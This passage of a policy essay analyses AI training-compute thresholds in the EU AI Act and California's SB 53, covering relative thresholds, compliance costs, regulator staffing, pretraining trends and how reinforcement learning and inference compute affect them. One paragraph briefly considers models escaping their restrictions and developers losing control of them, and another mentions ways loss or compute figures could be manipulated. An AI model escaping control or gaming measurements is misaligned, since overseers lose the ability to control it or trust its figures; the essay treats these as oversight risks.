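| New models above it | 3 | 3 |
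| New models above a fixed 10^25 | 3 | 5 |
| All models above a fixed 10^25 | 3 | 8 |

The number of new models above the relative threshold stays the same because only the ratio between each model and the largest one matters. This is why Kumar and Manning's median stays between 14 and 16 new models a year while the other columns rise. That range fits well with the advice in one of the Joint Research Centre's studies to target the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The number would change with a different fraction, since about seven new models a year use at least roughly a third of the largest run's compute, and between 20 and 24 use at least roughly a thirtieth.

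The total stays stable only if older models stop being covered. In the invented industry, all three models from the first period drop out in the second, including the one that had been the largest in the world. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, as the *International AI Safety Report* estimates, a record-breaking model would stop being covered after about 17 months, even if millions of people still used it. If older models stayed covered, the total would still grow, but by about 15 models a year instead of an ever larger number.

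Even the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest is stable only while the largest run keeps growing. In Epoch's data, the largest new model of 2024 was GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which was smaller than the 2023 record. Other developers caught up, and Kumar and Manning's median count for 2024 rises to 31, about twice the usual number.

By Epoch's estimates, the largest model on the list at the start of 2025 was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the rule would have set the threshold at 5 × 10^24. In February, one company's release, Grok-3, would have raised it ninefold to 4.6 × 10^25. Only six of the 25 models on the list with a numerical estimate exceed that level. GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B would no longer have been covered.

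The rule would probably also have missed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which roughly matched Grok-3 on benchmarks. Epoch's best estimate of its training compute is 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, though the range goes up to 10^26. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a weaker model from 2023, would have stayed above the threshold. Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest run therefore controls the number of covered models fairly well, but it is a rather poor way to choose the most capable ones.

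### What it costs to cross the threshold

Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP is cheap by the standards of the leading laboratories. Anthropic has suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and Epoch used that figure to estimate the model's training compute at 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

Compliance costs are harder to estimate because they depend largely on how strictly regulators interpret the duties. Reporting alone takes little work. BIS expected its proposed rule to take 5,000 hours a year, which would be about 330 hours for each of 15 companies, or two months of one person's work. The EU requires much more than reporting.

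Suppose the EU's duties cost $2 million per model. At Heim and Koessler's price of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, they would add 29% to the chip cost of a model just above the threshold, but only about 0.3% for a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. A developer near the threshold would therefore have a good reason to stop at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, or not to release the model in the EU. Raising the threshold would help these developers. Those just above the new threshold would still bear the cost, but could more easily afford it.

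A growing number of covered models is a weaker reason to raise the threshold in California than in the EU, because the burden on companies is much lighter. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and most of those companies already have teams to handle them. One more model above 10^26 usually means one more transparency report.

### The Commission's capacity

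The Commission has few people to supervise these models. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026, days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. Other counts are slightly higher. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in a parliamentary reply that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit (quoted by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of those 40 have technical backgrounds. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the *New York Times* also found about 40 people in the unit in September.

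AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported on 1 August that the EU AI Office was adding 38 people, but critics want far more. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has argued that the compliance and safety units alone need at least 200 staff, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The Transformer article also compares the office's €46.5 million in funding with the £100 million that Britain's AI institute started with.

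A team of 40 would have 1.2 people for each of the 33 models on Epoch's list. If Kumar and Manning's medians are right, the same team would have about one person for every two models at the end of 2026 and one for every four at the end of 2028. Keeping the ratio at 1.2 would take 200 people by then, which is also Voss's number. If the threshold were set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, there would be about 15 new models a year to examine, and a team of 40 would have 2.7 people for each.

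These ratios somewhat overstate the problem. Some of the models are not on the EU market, and a company's models often share the same safety procedures and much of the same paperwork. The Commission can also examine the riskiest models first and leave the others until something goes wrong. Kumar and Manning point out that governments could hire more staff and lighten the duties for less risky models instead of excluding models from the rules.

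A higher threshold wouldn't remove all of the work either, because someone would still have to check the models near it. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), warns that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and calls for the capacity to verify claims about compute.

### Whether an overtaken model stays dangerous

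The main objection to raising the threshold is that a model doesn't become safer when others overtake it. Suppose a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP can guide a novice through the hardest steps of making a biological weapon. Two years later, the largest training run uses 10^27 FLOP, but the older model's instructions work as well as before. It may even be more dangerous, since cheaper chips let more people run it.

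Kumar and Manning leave open whether a relative threshold is better. They think it depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute behind a model or from how that amount compares with the frontier. Supporters of a higher threshold have two good answers to the objection, but neither works for every kind of risk.

One argument for exempting models that have been overtaken by larger ones is that defences improve. The argument is strongest for cyberattacks, but even there, fixes have to reach users, and many hospitals and factories run old systems for years. Biological defences improve much more slowly, because vaccines, disease surveillance and the screening of DNA orders all take years to build. A regulator who wants to exempt overtaken models should therefore have evidence that the relevant defences have improved, and the release of a larger model isn't evidence of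 that.

The other answer is that one more model of a familiar kind adds little risk. If ten models can already help an attacker, an eleventh hardly matters. A simple calculation supports this. Let p be the chance that a model's safeguards stop a particular attacker. If n equally capable models have independent safeguards, the chance that at least one of them helps the attacker is:

1 − p^n

With p = 0.9, the chance is 10% for one model, 65% for ten and 69% for eleven. The first model adds ten percentage points, and the eleventh adds fewer than four.

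But a higher threshold exempts a whole group of models at once. Suppose the law's duties kept p at 0.99 for all ten models, and p falls to 0.9 when the duties end. The attacker's chance of getting help then rises from about 10% to 65%. These figures are only an illustration, because they assume that safeguards fail independently, and in practice the same trick often works on several models. They still show that a small extra risk from one model is a poor argument for exempting ten.

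The argument from small extra risk is much stronger when someone has already published the parameters of an equally capable model. An attacker can run that model privately and remove its safeguards, so strict duties for the other ten models do little to prevent this kind of misuse.

It works badly for accidents in which developers lose control of a model. Attackers need only one model that helps them, but every model that can escape its restrictions is a separate source of accidents. If the chance of an accident is small for each model, ten such models in use are roughly ten times as likely to cause one as a single model. Better monitoring could reduce the danger from older models, particularly if companies use stronger models to watch weaker ones, but that again depends on what companies do.

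Neither side's argument has much bearing on harms that depend on the number of users, such as those from a biased model. A model surpassed by newer ones can do more of this damage with 100 million users than the newest model can with 10,000. The problem usually shrinks as people move to newer models, but a regulator can measure that shift directly by counting users, as the Commission may do when it designates a model.

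Supporters of a relative threshold are right about risks that come from being ahead. A country or company with a much better model than everyone else may gain a military or commercial advantage, which it loses when others catch up. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which was meant to keep the United States and its allies in the lead, used a threshold of 10^26. A threshold that rises with the largest training run suits that aim well. It also suits the search for unknown dangers, which usually appear first in the most advanced models.

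A law that aims at both new and familiar dangers could use two thresholds. The most expensive duties, such as repeated outside evaluation, would apply above a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, where Kumar and Manning expect about 15 new models a year. Incident reporting and protection against theft would continue to apply above a fixed amount of compute. A developer could leave this lower tier by showing that its model has no dangerous capabilities beyond those of an openly available model.

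## What a pretraining slowdown would mean for the threshold

A threshold tied to the largest training run rises only if training runs keep growing, and since late 2024 many people in the field have doubted that they will. The claimed slowdown could mean either that developers stop making pretraining runs larger, or that runs still grow but the extra compute no longer makes models much better. In both versions, capability keeps rising through reinforcement learning, better data and more inference compute.

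A frontier-relative threshold stays where it is if training runs stop growing. If runs keep growing without producing more capable models, the threshold keeps rising and ends up covering the most expensive models instead of the most capable ones.

### The slowdown of 2024 and 2025

GPT-5 is the best-known example of a smaller run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains why OpenAI probably chose one. Until about September 2024, most language models took 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Researchers then found ways to make much more reinforcement learning worthwhile, producing "reasoning models" that work through a problem at length before answering. By Epoch's rough estimate, these methods gave the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. A developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million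 on post-training could cut pretraining to $20 million and keep post-training at $2 million.

OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks it had too little time for the necessary experiments because of competition. If Epoch is right, OpenAI used its compute where it brought the largest gains in 2025, and that choice doesn't show that pretraining had stopped working.

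Other developers also held back on training compute. According to Epoch, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much as GPT-4 had. The largest training runs were growing about fivefold a year, which would mean a more than 50-fold increase over the same period, but the largest models were often not the best.

The evidence that larger training runs had stopped bringing worthwhile improvements comes mainly from GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI found the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord cites reports from leading laboratories that models much larger than GPT-4 had brought only modest practical gains. He suggests that developers were running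 out of good text. The internet still held about 30 times as much unused text as GPT-4's pretraining had used, but much of it was poor.

Better data can make up for some missing compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of training methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and newer methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, so the split between data and methods may be different at the frontier.

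### What changed in 2026

Pretraining looks much healthier in the figures that OpenAI's chief scientist released in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the loss of OpenAI's models after pretraining, as "log-perplexity". Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. The model predicts each token of a text it hasn't seen, and the measure is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the correct tokens:

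L = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pn) / n

A lower L is better, and e^(−L) is the probability the model typically gave to the correct token. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), L was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a probability of 37%), 0.91 for GPT-4 (40%) and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics (47%).

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, so the result might differ for other kinds of text. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a curve showing that loss has been falling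 for Anthropic's models too.

These figures are strong evidence that pretraining still produces gains. The effect on overall capability is less clear, because two broader capability indices show no similar break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

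It is harder to establish whether the runs themselves are growing. Loss also falls when data and methods improve, and Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training FLOP, which OpenAI didn't publish. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) gives a plausible account in which OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of research and a lot of spare compute at once. If so, part of the slowdown came from engineering trouble at one company, whose runs are growing again.

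Epoch predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that the compute used for reinforcement learning had been growing much faster than the compute used for pretraining, by one estimate tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that starts at 1% of pretraining compute would match it after eight months and be ten times as large after a year. Developers then couldn't keep scaling post-training without using more compute in total. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but without a compute figure that could be used to check the prediction.

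Developers don't lack money for larger training runs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But developers can also spend this money on experiments or on serving customers.

A lasting plateau in pretraining therefore looks unlikely. The other half of the claim, that capability also rises through other means, is much better supported. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links an acceleration in capabilities to heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and reasoning tokens, which all arrived within a few months of each other. The only one of its four metrics that showed no acceleration came from a test that allows a model just five attempts and no external tools, unlike the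 tasks that recent reinforcement learning has focused on.

Comparisons of individual models show that capability can rise without a lower pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but scored 127 and 149 on a composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to a Chinese news article, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网, 2026).

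### Three conclusions from the same premise

Suppose that pretraining does stop growing while capability keeps rising. People could then draw three different conclusions about the threshold:

- Lower it, because strong models will appear below it.
- Don't raise it, because the largest runs are no longer moving away from it.
- Freeze it, because a number that has stopped tracking capability isn't worth recalibrating.

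Lowering the threshold is useful only if compute still separates strong models from weak ones at the new level. If reasoning methods let a model with a tenth of the pretraining compute match its predecessors, a threshold of 10^26 operations that counts only pretraining would have to fall to 10^25 to cover it. The lower threshold would also cover every ordinary model between those two levels. If most of those are harmless, a capability test would work better.

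The argument against raising the threshold fails if smaller developers keep catching up. If the largest run stays at 10^27 for three years while 15 more companies reach 10^26, the regulator will have many more models to supervise, and that workload is still a reason to raise the threshold. The argument also fails if reinforcement learning keeps total training compute growing, since the laws now in force count that compute too.

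The weakest of the three arguments is that the threshold should be frozen because training compute no longer tracks capability. If that were true, it would be a reason to replace the threshold rather than freeze it. The evidence also doesn't show that compute has become useless as a measure. GPT-4.5 and o3 show that ranking two good models by compute can put the less capable one first. But compute may still distinguish both from a model trained with a thousandth as much, which is mostly what an initial filter has to do.

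### When reinforcement learning counts

Take a model with 5 × 10^25 operations of pretraining, half of California's threshold. The developer follows this with either the same amount of reinforcement learning or ten times as much:

| Reinforcement learning | Total | If post-training counts | If only pretraining counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | Reaches 10^26 at the very end; any further training crosses it | Never crosses |
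| 5 × 10^26 | 5.5 × 10^26 | Crosses after a tenth of the reinforcement learning | Never crosses |

The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the first version is just outside it until the developer makes a small update. If the second version's reinforcement learning takes 90 days at a steady pace, the model crosses the threshold on the ninth day. Under the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, both versions cross a fifth of the way through pretraining.

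Both ratios are plausible. Ord cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining when it developed Grok 4. When Heim and Koessler advised against counting post-training, the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, added about 14% to pretraining compute. At 14%, the model in the example would have reached 5.7 × 10^25, so counting post-training would have made no difference. Heim and Koessler did recognise that post-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. California and the EU were right to count it, given the present scale of reinforcement learning.

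If reinforcement learning counts toward the threshold, there is still a question about which operations it includes. The model first writes attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and then learns from them, which takes about six. If the model writes ten attempts of equal length and trains on only one, writing takes 20 units of compute and learning takes six, so writing makes up 77% of the total. A developer that left out the writing could report 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning as 1.2 × 10^25. SB 53's reference to reinforcement learning most naturally includes both steps, but it would help if California said so explicitly.

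A rule that ignored post-training would also give developers a reason to shift compute into it. Kaplan raises this objection to Pachocki's proposal that laboratories agree on shared limits based partly on pretraining loss. He thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of making models behave in ways people don't intend, and 凤凰网 reports Anthropic's evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. A reporting threshold creates the same incentive as a limit, but a weaker one.

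Post-training may also improve models much further without larger pretraining runs. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) finds it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. A threshold based only on pretraining compute could miss that development.

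### Why inference compute escapes the threshold

Inference happens after training, so it adds nothing to the number that the law looks at. Including it in the total wouldn't help much either. Suppose a model uses 200 billion parameters for each token and reasons for a million tokens about one problem. At two operations per parameter, that takes:

2 × (200 × 10^9) × 10^6 = 4 × 10^17 FLOP

Long reasoning that takes 4 × 10^17 operations might determine whether a model solves a problem, but it would add only one 250-millionth of 10^26 to the total. If the law added up all use by all customers, a billion 1,000-token answers per day would reach 10^26 in 250 days. A weak but popular chatbot would then cross the threshold, while a dangerous model used for a few difficult tasks would not. Inference compute also depends on how much users are willing to spend, which a developer can't know before training.

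Ord made the best-known argument that inference scaling undermines compute thresholds. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27. Somebody who needs only a few answers, for instance about biological weapons, could afford that increase more easily than a company that serves millions of customers.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) warned in its original February version that inference scaling could "derail" governance by compute thresholds. The milder October version says thresholds need not be abandoned, because models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from more inference and will probably remain the most capable.

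*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tested the argument on public benchmark results. On a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that models trained with 10^25 FLOP reached with 111,300 tokens. The paper describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference for each order of magnitude less training compute, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

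Ord's example requires 10,000 times more inference to be worth 1,000 times more training compute. If the exchange continued at 1.4, it would be worth about 700 times more, and at 1.2 about 2,000 times more, so neither rate refutes the example. The better reply is that the exchange doesn't continue. In every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off once models used enough tokens, and models with more training compute did better at any given number of tokens.

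The benefit of thinking longer also depends on the task, as a comparison of two open models from OpenAI shows. One was trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token on a scientific programming test, but the smaller one gained more on a customer-service test. Ruiloba Portilla found that larger models tended to gain more than smaller ones on harder tests. If the most dangerous tasks are also among the hardest, a small model is less likely to manage them just by thinking longer.

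The reply may not hold for long. The number of tokens that models can use productively has generally been rising, and the analysis doesn't cover repeated sampling, in which a user generates many answers and keeps the best. Public data are sparse and mostly concern science, mathematics and programming. For now, the evidence suggests that inference makes a compute threshold less precise, by roughly a factor of ten on some tasks, but doesn't make it useless.

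A second threshold can't easily fix this. Ord considers covering models above 10^24 FLOP of pretraining if their post-training prepares them for heavy inference, but thinks this would "blur the clear demarcation lines" that make thresholds work. Since most new language models can reason at length, it might also in effect cut California's threshold a hundredfold. Testing models with a large inference budget is more practical, though it helps only with models that the law already covers. Ord notes that the EU's code of practice for advanced models already requires developers to take inference compute into account.

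Inference can also make the next model stronger. A developer can let a model reason at length, train it or a successor to produce the same answers without the long reasoning, and repeat. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. Its final version was rated 5,185 when it searched through possible moves and 3,055, about the level of a human professional, when it did not.

Ord is unsure whether this works for language models. Ruiloba Portilla found no direct evidence of it but thinks it remains a challenge for thresholds, partly because the cost of running models at a given level of performance has fallen by a median of 73-fold a year. This compute goes into training, unlike a customer's inference, so the EU can count it. The total grows with every round if the developer keeps training the same model, but if it trains a new model each time, the EU doesn't count the compute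 used to train the parent models.

### Hooker's critique and the replies

Ord's argument concerns one way in which compute can fail to track capability. Sara Hooker, then head of the research laboratory Cohere For AI, made a broader case in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), before reasoning models existed. She argued that the link between a model's compute and its risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that people overestimate their ability to predict which abilities appear at which scale. She called hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes.

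Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had identified relevant problems but misdescribed what the laws do. A threshold can be rough if it is only an initial filter, so their reply applies better to the EU's presumption than to SB 53's definition.

Another reply, in Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, was that the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. That was a good argument when GPT-4 was the leading model, but GPT-5 and o3 have since weakened it. Hooker was right that the relationship between training compute and capability could change quickly.

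Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that thresholds give developers one more incentive to use less compute. This incentive probably matters only near the threshold, because the cost of compute already gives developers a strong reason to use less.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends thresholds on the grounds that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models well themselves, and that registering a model that turns out to be safe does little harm. A pretraining slowdown weakens this argument less than the others because it doesn't depend on compute being a good measure, only on the lack of a better one that is available early.

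A threshold based on pretraining loss would reflect improvements in data and methods that a count of operations misses. But a developer learns the exact loss only by training the model, and loss is easier to manipulate than compute. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which would have infinite measured perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Regulators would need auditors to look for subtler tricks of this kind. Loss also misses gains from reinforcement learning, which a count of total training compute at least partly reflects.

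Hooker's critique doesn't support a freeze. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on her essay, recommends dynamic thresholds instead of static ones, along with additional measures and clearer rules for counting FLOP.

### The case for freezing the number

The best argument for leaving the threshold alone is that nobody knows which way it should move. Reasoning models are a reason to lower it, the growing number of covered models is a reason to raise it, and the state of pretraining is uncertain because developers don't publish their compute. A regulator that waits avoids a change it might have to reverse a year later.

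Developers would also gain predictability, which matters more as reinforcement learning grows, because a company may keep training a model for months after release.

Jurisdictions can share a threshold more easily if it is stable. The executive order, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act all use 10^26, for example. If each jurisdiction recalibrated based on its own view of the slowdown, the EU might lower its threshold to 3 × 10^24 while California raised its own to 3 × 10^26, widening the gap between them from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100. A freeze would prevent this, but the EU or California would still have to change its threshold for the two to match. They would also need the same counting rules, or they could calculate different totals for the same training run.

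Regulators could deal with exceptions individually. If a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP performs as well as the leading models because of unusually good reinforcement learning, the European Commission can designate it without also designating every other model trained with that much compute. This approach makes sense while compute is a poor guide to particular models but still works as a rough filter.

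### The cost of waiting

OpenAI's loss figures show how long a regulator could rely on outdated evidence. Suppose the Commission had decided at the end of 2025 to leave its threshold alone because pretraining seemed to have stalled. The trend changed in February 2026, but OpenAI published its figures only on 22 November. A delegated act begun in December would take effect in about June 2027, 16 months after the change. If loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, it would fall by about 0.21 over those months, more than twice the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

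The figures OpenAI voluntarily published don't prove that the Commission should have changed the threshold, because they don't show how much compute the new models took. They do show that a plateau is a poor reason to leave the threshold unchanged for long.

Leaving a threshold too high is usually a worse mistake than leaving it too low, because the law may then miss a dangerous model. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* treats the harm from unnecessary registration as practically negligible next to AI's risks to society. That is about right for a law that mainly requires reports, but it understates the burden that the EU's full set of duties can place on a smaller company.

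The power to designate models below the threshold reduces the risk of waiting, but only where regulators have that power. SB 53 doesn't provide it, so if California left its threshold unchanged, a strong model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would fall outside the law's definition until the Legislature acted. In the EU, the Commission first has to find the model, and a provider below the threshold normally has no duty to report it. A team of about 40 people can find and designate a few unusual models. If reinforcement learning made strong models below 10^25 common, the team would be designating them one after another, often after release, and a lower threshold would be fairer and quicker.

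*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends that regulators be able to revise thresholds quickly because the technology changes fast. This is compatible with leaving the threshold unchanged for now, as long as someone can end the freeze. A regulator could promise developers not to change the threshold for 12 months unless tests showed that several models below it had a dangerous ability already known from models above it. The Commission could make this promise under its existing powers. California could also promise the 12 months, but no official there could end the freeze early if the exception applied.
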